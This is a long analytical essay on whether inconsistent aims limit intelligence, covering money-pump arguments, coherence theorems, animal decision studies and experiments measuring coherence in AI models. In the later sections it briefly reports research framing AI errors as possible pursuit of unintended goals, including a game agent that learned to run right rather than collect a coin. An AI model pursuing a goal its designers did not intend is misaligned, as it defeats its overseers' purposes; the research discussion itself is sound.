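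One argument for contextual values is that contextual functions far outnumber fixed ones. With five contexts and ten possible favourite outcomes, there are 100,000 ways to assign a favourite to each context, and only ten assign the same favourite to all five. This imbalance would be strong evidence if minds were random draws from the possibilities, but evolution and learning discard most of them. A contextual function with a few recognisable contexts can rule out some behaviour, but one that counts every moment as a new context fits any behaviour, as Shah's function does.

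### Judging a function by its predictions

A commenter on Sotala's post defends utility functions as models, which should be judged by how well they predict. They argue that microeconomics predicts human behaviour quite well by assuming that people are fairly rational. For instance, it predicts that people buy less of a good when its price rises and that price ceilings cause shortages. Sotala concedes that thinking of people as having utility functions can be useful, as long as one remembers that this simplification suits only some situations.

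The defence is sound in principle, but these examples are weak evidence that individuals maximise utility. Demand for coffee would fall as its price rose even if shoppers had no preference about it. If each had £20 and spent a random share of it on coffee, half on average, they would buy an average of five cups each at £2 a cup and two and a half at £4. A better test would be to predict what a particular person will do in a situation that wasn't used to build the model.

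The best model depends on the question. Suppose the saver is angry on five days out of 30. A function that always favours saving predicts what she does on the other 25, which may be good enough for a bank that wants to estimate its deposits. A state-dependent function can predict all 30, if someone can tell when she is angry. But neither predicts that she will pay to lock up her savings on Sunday and pay again to unlock them on Wednesday, so a friend she has asked to look after her bank card needs a model with two sets of aims.

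### Which overrides defeat the model

The two fees can help distinguish these cases. On a calm day, someone offers to lock the saver's savings for £2. On an angry day when her savings are locked, no matter who locked them, someone offers to unlock them for £5.

| Pays for the lock when calm | Pays to unlock when angry | Preferences that could explain this |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | One function that treats anger as a circumstance |
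| No | No | One function on which neither service is worth its price, or incomplete preferences with vetoes |
| Yes | No | One function that counts the strain of resisting temptation, or two sets of aims and a £5 fee that is high enough to deter her |
| Yes | Yes, every week | Two sets of aims that alternate |

Only the last pattern, when she can foresee it, rules out every stable utility function over outcomes. If she pays for neither service, her preferences may still be incomplete, and testing this would require offering her other exchanges. If they are incomplete, no single utility function fits them either, but she does not undo her own choices, and a set of utility functions describes her well.

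Premise 2 is therefore too broad. An override that changes what a person wants for an hour is compatible with one utility function if she accepts it once she is calm again. An override she regrets is also compatible if she just failed to foresee it. Contradictory overrides that recur predictably are not compatible with one utility function, but the conflict may be limited to one part of a person's life. Someone whose aims about money conflict every week may have consistent aims at work.

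## How much incoherence costs an agent

The saver who locks her savings every Sunday and unlocks them every Wednesday pays £364 a year in fees and gets nothing for it. Premise 3, that very high capability requires coherence, is a generalisation from losses like hers. How convincing the premise is depends on which kinds of incoherence cause losses and how large those losses are.

### The argument from dominated strategies

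*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the argument without axioms, assuming only that an agent should not throw away things it wants. In one example, Robert, a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million, wants to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he saves two fewer lives and spends $900,000 more than if he had chosen the machine instead. To avoid all mistakes of this kind, he has to decide as if he had put a single price on a life, accepting whatever costs less per life and refusing whatever costs more. This rule is less exact when some options may be too large for his budget. Robert need not have this price in mind, and might find the idea offensive.

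A second example has no common unit such as lives. A woman starts with eight apples and one orange and makes three trades.

| Trade | Apples afterwards | Oranges afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 1 |
| Eight apples for two oranges | 0 | 3 |
| One orange for two apples | 2 | 2 |
| One orange for three apples | 5 | 1 |

She ends up with three fewer apples than she started with. If she preferred the result of each trade to what she had before it, she would have to prefer five apples and an orange to eight apples and an orange. The only utility functions that fit her trades are ones in which extra apples are worthless or bad.

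For choices under risk, Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A switch selects between option A, the $1 million, and option B, the 90% chance of $5 million. It starts at A, and the person gets the selected option only if a coin lands tails. Before the toss, A is a 50% chance of $1 million and B is a 45% chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, A is $1 million for certain, so they pay another penny to move the switch back.

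The general form of the argument has two premises. An agent that does not choose as if it were maximising expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in some situations, and a sufficiently capable agent will not follow dominated strategies. So a sufficiently capable agent will choose as if it were maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he thinks a machine far more intelligent than humans might still look coherent to them, because they could not spot its mistakes.

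### What the theorems assume

Yudkowsky describes his examples as glimpses of a large family of "coherence theorems". Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviewed the theorems that people cite and found none that supports the argument's first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links four axioms to expected utility and doesn't involve dominated strategies. Savage's theorem does much the same. Dutch book arguments show that agents with certain inconsistent beliefs, such as a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails, will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but these arguments place no limits on an agent's preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky calls the real argument, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

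Thornley is most concerned with completeness, because an agent can lack it and still avoid every loss. Suppose someone cannot rank a wedding album against a Fabergé egg, whether or not a dollar comes with the egg. They trade the egg and the dollar for the album. If they then traded the album for the egg alone, they would have lost a dollar. Thornley's remedy, which resembles Petersen's rule for comparing plans, is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down, so the person keeps the album. Following this remedy never requires them to act against a preference, provided that their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming, and they can predict their own later choices.

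A commenter on the post gave a short proof that an agent with fixed prices for moving between situations can avoid every money pump only if its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that it only rules out cycles. An agent can have no cyclic preferences and still not maximise expected utility.

Independence is open to a similar reply. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that an agent can drop this axiom without becoming irrational or exploitable. In the switch example, the person loses the second penny only because they reconsider after the coin lands. If they had decided at the start to leave the switch at B, they would have paid one penny for the gamble they preferred at the time. Maximising expected utility may not even be enough to avoid dominated strategies. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* reports a proof that, under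 Savage's axioms, some dominated acts have the same expected utility as acts that dominate them.

So premise 3 fails if it means that only an expected utility maximiser can avoid dominated strategies. But these replies do not help the saver, because each describes an agent that makes a plan, or remembers what it has turned down, and then acts accordingly. The saver does not keep on Wednesday to what she decided on Sunday. The gaps in the theorems allow for capable agents with unusual but steady preferences, while premise 1 is about people whose aims are unsteady.

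### Whether anyone collects the losses

An agent that could lose money in some series of trades loses nothing until somebody offers it those trades. Bales makes this point about advanced AI, and it applies equally to people. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means to do so. For example, if the preferences concern a rare mineral, the exploiter needs some of it. Coherence also doesn't protect an agent against the usual ways people take advantage of one another, such as fraud, threats and better information about the stock market.

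Bales adds that making preferences consistent takes effort, which might save more money if it went into learning about finance instead. Some successful institutions have never made their preferences consistent. Many company boards decide by majority vote, and three directors who each have a consistent ranking can together produce a cycle, as the adviser's three daily rankings of meeting places did. Companies have kept majority voting in competitive markets, presumably because such cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other benefits.

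In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) looked for evidence that incoherence harms people. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive choice, and none showed anyone repeatedly losing money because of intransitive choices. Of 1,036 articles on procedural invariance and preference reversals, four tested what happens when someone trades against people who reverse their preferences. These people mostly learned to stop. In one experiment, the rate of reversals started at 33%, fell by half after three rounds of such trading, and was below 5% after nine. In another, a group's reversals fell from 55 to one after three transactions. Arkes and his co-authors also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of harmful incoherence. They received ten and judged that only one deserved a closer look.

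They stress that the lack of evidence that incoherence does harm doesn't show it is harmless, since hardly anyone had looked. The trading experiments also show people at their best, because the losses were in cash and came within minutes. Someone who takes up the violin every January and quits every April sees no such immediate loss, and may never add up the time and money spent.

Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment by Berg, Eckel and Johnson in which more than 800 people answered 72 questions about money. Those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who did not, even after the experimenters controlled for household income, success at school and attitudes to risk. A single experiment can't show that inconsistency helps, but this one suggests that it doesn't always hurt.

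Arkes and his co-authors also cite a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer of an animal that can feed in three places, A, B and C, and may starve in winter or be killed by a predator. Over a wide range of energy reserves, the animal is most likely to survive if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. This is weaker evidence against coherence than it seems, because a utility function that scores survival fits all three choices. The cycle appears only if an observer treats the feeding places as the outcomes.

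Someone with cyclic preferences among wallpapers is safe if nobody exploits them, but a person who works against herself can lose out even without an exploiter. Nobody set out to exploit the saver, and she would lose the time it takes to change her mind even if her bank charged nothing. Yudkowsky notes that the penny in his examples can stand for this kind of lost time.

### Pressure to reform

Grace (2021) defends a weaker thesis than premise 3 in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. In her view, incoherence creates a pressure towards coherence, which may or may not be strong enough to matter. The pressure can come from the agent, if it notices the waste and wants to stop it. It can also come from whatever shapes the agent, such as a designer or natural selection, or from competitors that waste less.

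Grace's thesis is partly a reply to Shah, who showed that any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace imagines a software assistant that agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally saves $1 by accepting a deal that only allows evening visits. The owner now pays $6 and cannot use the morning classes. If the assistant's internal workings make it prefer both better memberships and saving money, and it weighs these differently each time, it has a reason to change. This is true even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

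Grace expects such changes to make agents more effective at pursuing goals. An agent that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it affects that outcome less than one that always works in the same direction. She compares the inconsistent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives, each of whom drops the last one's policies. But she does not know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. It has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, though she warns against inferring too much from this, because computers have quickly done other things that took humans that long. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* suggests that the pressure increases with capability, so humans would be only partly coherent and a far more capable AI would be close to fully coherent. This would reconcile premise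 3 with the success of incoherent humans, but the post presents it as plausible and gives no measurements.

A more basic difficulty with the pressure from within is that, as Grace concedes in a note, a truly incoherent creature may have no reason by its own standards to reform. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They could buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, or buy it for $1 and sell it for $2, and by repeating such trades move from any sum to any other without making a trade they mind. A critic may tell them that they have lost $1, but they found every trade acceptable. Their preferences give them no reason to correct one rate rather than the other, or to correct either.

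This objection is strongest when the incoherence affects everything the agent values. The saver's doesn't, because although on Sunday she wants her savings locked and on Wednesday she wants them unlocked, on both days she prefers more money to less. She could draw lots once a year to decide whether the savings stay locked, with odds that match the share of the week they spend locked now. On average, they would be locked about as much of the time as before, and she would pay at most £5 instead of £364. Both sets of aims therefore give her a reason to stop paying every week, although neither settles which should take priority. She might not respect the result on a Wednesday, though.

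Experiments have given different results on how often people want to make their choices coherent. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that many people revised their choices to fit axioms they had endorsed. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the experiment's design had encouraged these revisions, partly because it presented the standard axioms alongside nonsensical ones. They left out the nonsensical axioms, let people revise all their choices, not just the inconsistent ones, and used gambles in which a person might break an axiom to avoid regret. They tested 237 people on four axioms, which gave 948 cases.

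| Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The person never broke the axiom | 59% |
| The person broke it, kept breaking it and rejected the axiom | 18% |
| The person broke it, corrected the choices and accepted the axiom | 8% |
| Unclear | 16% |

About 70% of the clear violations were therefore deliberate, and about 30% were mistakes. When one gamble was plainly better in its odds and prizes, people were about as likely to stand by a violation as to correct it. For the other three axioms, including transitivity, they stood by most of their violations. Herweg and colleagues chose gambles that gave people a reason to break the axioms, so their figures are weak evidence about contradictions that serve no purpose. They do show that people often see a violation and feel no need to correct it. The saver, by contrast, would presumably be glad to be rid of her fees.

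### Four illustrations of the cost

A penny lost to a switch has no bearing on whether humans could be superintelligent. What matters is how much more a person would achieve if they stopped working against themselves. Sohl-Dickstein suggests a simple approximation, which we can write as

E = C × f,

where C is an agent's total capability, f is the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently, and E is the capability that actually serves the agent's objective. Making an agent perfectly coherent raises f to 1 and so multiplies E by 1/f.

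Nobody has measured f for a human life. Household shopping data contain mostly small violations, but they may be a poor guide to how consistently people make career choices. The four cases below use invented figures to illustrate how the answer depends on the way overrides cause harm.

| Illustration | With overrides | Without overrides | Gain from coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all effort is wasted | 50 units of progress | 100 units | 2 times |
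| 100 efforts point forwards or backwards at random | About 10 units | 100 units | About 10 times |
| Gains compound for 40 years at 7% or 14% | 15-fold growth | 189-fold growth | About 13 times |
| A plan has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of ruin | 37% chance of success | 100% | 2.7 times |

In the first case, a novelist writes for eight hours a day and throws away half of what she writes because her mood has changed. Perfect coherence could at most double her output. If she threw away only a tenth, perfect coherence would add 11%.

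Effort that undoes earlier effort does more damage than effort that is merely wasted. Suppose each of 100 independent efforts is equally likely to move a project one unit forwards or one unit backwards. The average progress is zero. Because the variances of independent steps add up, the typical distance from the starting point is the square root of 100, or 10 units, and about half the time the project ends up behind where it started. Those 10 units are 10% of what the efforts could have achieved if they had all moved the project forwards. The percentage falls as the project gets longer, since 10,000 such efforts typically move it 100 units, or 1% of what they could have achieved.

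But people are rarely that aimless. If 60 of every 100 efforts go forwards and 40 go backwards, the project advances by 20 units on average, and 10,000 efforts advance it by 2,000. Average net progress stays at 20% of total effort however long the project lasts. A modest but steady tendency in the right direction therefore prevents most of the damage that pure randomness would do to a long project.

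The case of compound growth shows how a small yearly loss can become a large one. Suppose a business could grow by 14% a year, and its owner's changes of mind reduce this to 7%. After one year the steadier owner is only 6.5% ahead. After ten years the business is almost twice as large as it would have been, and after 40 years

1.14⁴⁰ ≈ 189, while 1.07⁴⁰ ≈ 15.

The owner wastes half the growth each year, yet ends up with about a thirteenth of what was possible. If we applied Sohl-Dickstein's formula to a single year, we would miss this, because losing effort early also means losing everything it would later have produced. Few things grow at a constant rate for 40 years, however. Markets fill up, so the real gap would probably be smaller.

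In the last case, a single override can ruin the whole plan, as when an angry partner walks out of a firm or an anxious one sells it. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of such an override, the plan succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 5% per step the probability is 0.6%, and perfect coherence would make success about 170 times as likely. These figures assume that an override ends the plan. If it only forces the person to repeat the step, a 1% chance lengthens the plan from 100 steps to about 101. Much of the harm therefore depends on whether a person can apologise, buy the shares back or start again, and people often arrange their affairs so that they can.

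Incoherence can do an agent a lot of harm, most of all where gains build on one another or one lapse is fatal. This gives some support to a moderate version of premise 3, on which an agent that keeps undoing its own work will achieve far less than it could, but not to a version that requires nearly perfect coherence. In three of the four illustrations, a person who removed half of their overrides would get a good part of the benefit of removing them all. For example, halving the risk per step from 1% to 0.5% raises the plan's chance of success from 37% to 61%.

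In all four illustrations, the person's abilities stay fixed. The novelist finishes more books, but only ones she was already able to write. Coherence could make a person superintelligent only if it raised C as well as f.

### A perfectly coherent mouse

A mouse with perfectly coherent preferences would trade off food, warmth and safety at consistent rates and never abandon a search for seeds without good reason. A utility function would describe everything it did. It would probably live longer than other mice and leave more offspring, but it could not learn algebra or plan a railway. In Sohl-Dickstein's formula, its f is 1, but its C is still the capability of a mouse. If a human has 1,000 times that capability and applies only a tenth of it coherently, the human is still 100 times as effective as the mouse.

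The mouse is a problem for premise 4. If an animal that is nowhere near superintelligent can be perfectly coherent, then humans' incoherence does not by itself explain why they are not superintelligent. The mouse does not refute premise 3, which is that coherence is necessary for very high capability, not that it is sufficient.

Someone who accepts premise 4 can reply that humans differ from mice in how much they can learn. A mouse that practised more steadily would soon reach the limits of its brain, and it lives only a couple of years. A person might spend decades on mathematics or languages, and overrides reduce that time. Suppose one student studies for three hours every day for 40 years, or 43,800 hours, while another with the same talent keeps giving up and manages half as much. The steadier student would surely know more, but how much more depends on how learning works.

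If each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to acquire, ability might grow like the business in the third illustration, and a steadier student could end up many times more able. If practice has diminishing returns, the difference is small. For example, if skill rose by one point each time the total hours doubled, the less steady student would reach 14.4 points and the steadier one 15.4, a difference of 7%. The first pattern seems more plausible for a person's total knowledge, and the second for a single skill such as chess or typing. It isn't obvious that memory or speed of thought would improve much under either pattern.

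Coherence could also raise ability more directly, if consistent thinking were more accurate, but the evidence for this is poor. Arkes and colleagues point out that someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance to the opposite, has perfectly coherent beliefs. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's estimates followed the rules of probability, and whether they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. They also found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to economic loss. The study covered only one topic and one group, so people who are unusually consistent in general might still be more accurate in general.

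A similar limit appears in work on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes ways to penalise a model for incoherent answers. The penalty is zero whenever some consistent set of beliefs or preferences could explain the model's behaviour. It doesn't determine which beliefs or preferences those are, so it can only complement other ways of training and evaluating a model. For example, a model that consistently recommended the worse of two medicines would incur no penalty, and would still need data about patients to learn which one works better.

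## Whether more intelligent agents are more coherent

If incoherence holds intelligence back, more intelligent agents should generally be more coherent. A strong correlation would not prove premise 4, because the same evolution or training could improve both. But the premise would be hard to defend if coherence were unrelated to intelligence or fell as intelligence rose. Researchers have compared animals, asked experts for their opinion and tested AI models, and their results conflict.

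### Predictable behaviour and coherent behaviour

chaosmage thinks the relation runs the wrong way for premise 4. Apes, on this account, behave more coherently than humans, because they do fewer kinds of things and switch between them fairly predictably. Cats are more coherent than apes, since anyone who knows a particular cat can tell roughly what it will do on a given day. Earthworms hardly differ from one another at all. They follow the nutrients around them and occasionally mate. Single-celled organisms are so regular that scientists hope to simulate them completely on ordinary computers.

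This ranks organisms by predictability, which is not the same as coherence. Oscar_Cunningham replied to chaosmage with the example of the *Sphex* wasp. Some of these wasps bring a paralysed insect to their nest, leave it near the opening and go inside to inspect. If an experimenter moves the insect a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the opening, leaves it there and inspects the nest again. The experimenter can repeat this several times, and by some accounts endlessly, without changing the wasp's routine.

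An observer who thought the wasp was trying to feed its young would expect it to take the insect inside after the second or third inspection. Someone who knew only the routine would predict the wasp's behavior better. The wasp is also much like the agent in the money pump, since each round leaves it where it started with less energy. One could write a utility function that rewards an inspection after every drag, but like Shah's function, it would only restate the routine.

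Human behaviour is harder to predict partly because people face more varied situations. Another commenter suggested that humans would look like equally simple maximisers if their options and senses were as limited as a cat's. Varied behaviour can also serve a single aim. Oscar_Cunningham points out that a utility maximiser will often begin by trying things out and settle down once it has learned enough. For example, someone who wants good dinners in a new town might eat at a different restaurant every night for two weeks, then always return to the best one.

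A very simple agent can still have coherent preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small neural networks to find one kind of object, such as a red cross, in eight-by-eight mazes. They then trained some of the networks again on a different object. They put each of 108 trained agents into mazes containing two objects, many in colours or shapes the agent had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts at each pair.

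The training did not require the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently. But Brown and Young found that they could use some of the pairs to give each object a score, then use the scores to predict which object an agent would favour in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These agents are a real counterpart of the perfectly coherent mouse, because their preferences are fairly consistent but they can only walk through small mazes.

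### Animals and slime moulds

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that simpler minds find the axioms of rational choice easier to follow, so it would be no paradox if people broke them more often than other animals do. One reason is that people take more of the context into account. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often refuse a small share because it is unfair. When experimenters adapted the game for chimpanzees in 2007, they reported that the chimpanzees took what they could get, regardless of fairness. Someone who would pick up £2 from the pavement but refuses £2 from a player who is keeping £8 looks inconsistent only to an observer who considers only the money.

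Stanovich also thinks that people respond to what an act symbolises. A voter may support a candidate who has no chance because the vote expresses loyalty. People also have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may prefer smoking but wish that he preferred abstaining. This matters most for premise 1, because an override is an action against an aim the person would state on reflection. An animal that doesn't reflect on its aims therefore can't have an override, however erratic its choices are.

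But other organisms do make erratic choices. Biologists often test for this with decoys. Suppose an animal can have plenty of food in a dangerous place or a little food in a safe one. Adding a third option, with even less food in an equally safe place, should make no difference, since the second option is better than the third. Yet such a decoy often makes the animal choose the second option more often. *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* lists reports of this effect in dogs, starlings, hummingbirds, honeybees and slime moulds.

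The slime mould is the most striking case because it is a single cell without neurons. *Decision-making without a brain* describes evidence from Latty and Beekman that it is prone to the same economically irrational decisions as humans and several animals. However, *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that slime moulds consistently choose the better of two options that differ in only one respect, such as food concentration, temperature or light. Irrational choices seem to start when an organism has to weigh one feature against another. Tversky's students could likewise easily tell a larger prize from a smaller one, but their preferences formed cycles when they had to weigh prizes against odds.

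Individual insects can also have cyclic preferences. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes *Vespula germanica* wasps that first searched for food by quantity and later by where they had found it before. This switch made their choices intransitive. Honeybees were similarly inconsistent when choosing among artificial flowers that differed in both height and the strength of the sugar solution inside.

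An ant colony is a more capable decision-maker than a single ant, and it can also be more consistent. Individual ants can compare nest sites, and in many species comparing options leads to inconsistent choices. Yet *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* reports that colonies choosing a new nest seem immune to this irrationality. A simple model can reproduce their behaviour. In it, each ant judges a nest against a fixed standard, recruits others if the nest is good enough, and otherwise keeps searching. Because no ant has to compare nests, a worse nest nearby can't distort an ant's judgement.

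Some of the inconsistency in animals may only be apparent. In an experiment on grey jays, one group of birds first chose 25 times between a tube with one raisin and a tube with three, all placed half a metre inside. Another group chose between two tubes that each held a single raisin. Both groups then faced the same choice between one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres inside, where a bird might feel less safe. The second group chose the three raisins more often. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that birds in the first group had already collected about 62 raisins each, and those in the second only about 25. A bird with less food in store has more to gain from three raisins, so one state-dependent utility function could fit both groups' choices.

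Nobody has given the same test to slime moulds, bees, birds and apes and compared their scores, so these experiments cannot show whether more intelligent organisms are more or less coherent. They do count against the idea that simple organisms are automatically coherent. A slime mould has no conflicting emotions or long-term plans, yet it still makes incoherent choices when it has to trade one good thing against another.

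### What experts think

In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein tried to measure how intelligence relates to coherence by asking scientists for their judgement. He recruited 14 people he knew, all of whom had or were working towards a doctorate and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities in total, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then sorted the whole list by intelligence, and six sorted it by coherence. One person did two of these tasks, but nobody ranked both qualities. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them his hypothesis, and he gave each of them the list in a different random order.

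He asked the first group to judge each entity's capability and to ignore how effectively the entity used it. He asked the second group several versions of one question: how closely each entity acted like something that maximises one unchanging utility function, whether its goals fitted together, and how far it avoided being a "hot mess" that works against itself.

When he averaged the rankings, the entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent. This was true among living creatures, among institutions and among AI models. At the same level of judged intelligence, the scientists considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures.

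The scientists agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein took this as a sign that they had understood the question differently, and he called the survey a pilot whose results were suggestive at most. He also acknowledged that people may call behaviour incoherent just because they don't understand it. A crow, for example, may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we can guess the reasons for less of what it does.

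This objection is serious because the effect it describes would produce the same result even if coherence had no relation to intelligence. A thermostat's purpose is easy to identify, but it takes detailed knowledge of a politician to explain why he supported a bill, opposed it a year later and then voted for it. The explanation may be a steady wish to stay in office.

Readers of the survey noticed another problem with the institutions. An organisation may become well known because it is clever or because it is single-minded, and one that is neither will rarely be listed. Suppose that organisations fall into four equal groups, clever and coherent, clever and incoherent, dull and coherent, and dull and incoherent, and that only the last group stays obscure. Among the well-known organisations, half of the clever ones are coherent, as are all of the dull ones. The list would then show a negative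 relation between cleverness and coherence that doesn't exist among organisations in general.

The scientists may still have been describing something real. A commenter on a later forum post gives the example of Google, which is far more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees, but probably less well coordinated. The same commenter imagines a student who learns enough theorems from a textbook to solve its exercises without connecting them to the rest of their mathematics. The student is better at mathematics than before, but their knowledge is less connected. Both have gained abilities faster than they have integrated them. But premise 1 requires that an agent undo its own work, and neither Google nor the student necessarily does that.

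### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

A team that included Sohl-Dickstein has since tested AI models instead of asking people about them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and asked whether their mistakes were the same each time. They used a standard result in statistics, which divides average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

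Bias is the distance between the average attempt and the right answer. Variance is the spread of the attempts around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It ranges from 0, when an agent always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its attempts vary but are right on average.

Suppose three carpenters each cut two planks that should be 100 centimetres long.

| Planks (cm) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
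|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 and 112 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 4% |
| 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 99 and 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The carpenter in the first row seems to be aiming at the wrong length, while the one in the second is aiming at the right length but can't hit it reliably. Hägele and colleagues ask which carpenter an advanced AI will resemble when it fails. A consistent error could mean that the AI is pursuing a goal its designers did not intend, while inconsistent errors would be more like industrial accidents.

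They tested models that were current in the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Most tasks were attempted at least 30 times. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This may be partly because models reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers also divided the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the errors in the longer half were considerably less consistent.

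Hägele and colleagues suggest that variation builds up over a long series of steps unless something corrects it. Averaging several attempts is one correction. If an agent's squared bias is 1 and its variance is 3, its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging three independent attempts cuts the variance to 1 and leaves the bias unchanged, so error-incoherence falls to 50%. In an experiment with o4-mini, variance fell in this way. Averaging helps little when an action can't be repeated, such as selling a house.

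The findings about model size, which matter more for premise 4, are mixed. The researchers compared versions of the Qwen3 model with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Larger versions made fewer errors of every kind. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy.

The clearest increase in error-incoherence came from an artificial task. The team trained small models to imitate, one step at a time, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a long, narrow valley. As the models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right destination sooner than they learned to move toward it steadily. In a blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the overall relation between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the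 result about long tasks their most robust finding.

### What a share of error can hide

The third carpenter in the table is the best of the three but has the highest possible error-incoherence. A forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, criticizes the measure for results like this. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as extremely incoherent, even though it is almost never wrong. A rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, would count as perfectly coherent. The post concludes that the measure has little to do with whether an agent pursues goals.

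The research team conceded in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. Another commenter pointed out that it is sometimes best to vary one's behaviour. For example, a perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses at random, and the measure would count this skill as noise.

One commenter defends the research by arguing that a capable agent with the wrong goal should make consistent errors. The commenter's example is an AI that was supposed to collect a coin in a video game but had learned to run to the right, and kept doing so after the coin had moved. If capable models mostly fail in varying ways, that is some evidence that they are not competently pursuing a wrong goal. This is a reasonable inference about the source of the remaining errors, but it doesn't show that more capable models contradict themselves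 more often.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show how far apart these two things can be. On multiple-choice questions, error-incoherence over a whole test is roughly

the number of attempts that differ from the model's most common answer ÷ the number of wrong attempts.

A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1, because all its wrong answers differ from its usual answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right one once scores 0.125.

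As models improve, this can make error-incoherence rise while their answers become steadier. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions many times.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it always gives the same wrong answer | 50 | 0 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 50, in 80% of attempts | 100, in 95% of attempts |
| Attempts that are wrong | 60% | 5% |
| Attempts that differ from its most common answer | 10% | 5% |
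| Error-incoherence | 17% | 100% |

The larger model departs from its usual answer half as often as the smaller one, but its error-incoherence is six times as high because it no longer makes consistent errors and its only remaining errors are occasional slips.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three model families. In two of those families, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model even though that model was more consistent, because of the choice of denominator.

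This criticism applies less to the finding about long reasoning. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, and lower accuracy tends to reduce error-incoherence, so this effect should have hidden the increase in error-incoherence with longer reasoning. Accuracy also can't easily explain the difference in error-incoherence between long and short attempts at the same question, since these were about equally accurate. Long chains of action do seem to make AI models less consistent.

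### Cycles in the choices of AI models

Preferences have no right answers against which to count errors, so Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested AI models much as psychologists test people. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders.

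They then looked for cycles among sets of three outcomes. A model with no preferences, choosing by coin toss, would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight equally likely patterns of choice for each set are cycles. The rate fell steeply as models' scores on a general-knowledge test rose, and it was below 1% in the largest models.

The researchers also fitted a utility function that allows for noise. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is

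P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ converts a distance into a probability by means of the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. For instance, if x is one unit better than y and both have a spread of 1, the model chooses x about 76% of the time. Functions of this kind fitted the choices of larger models better.

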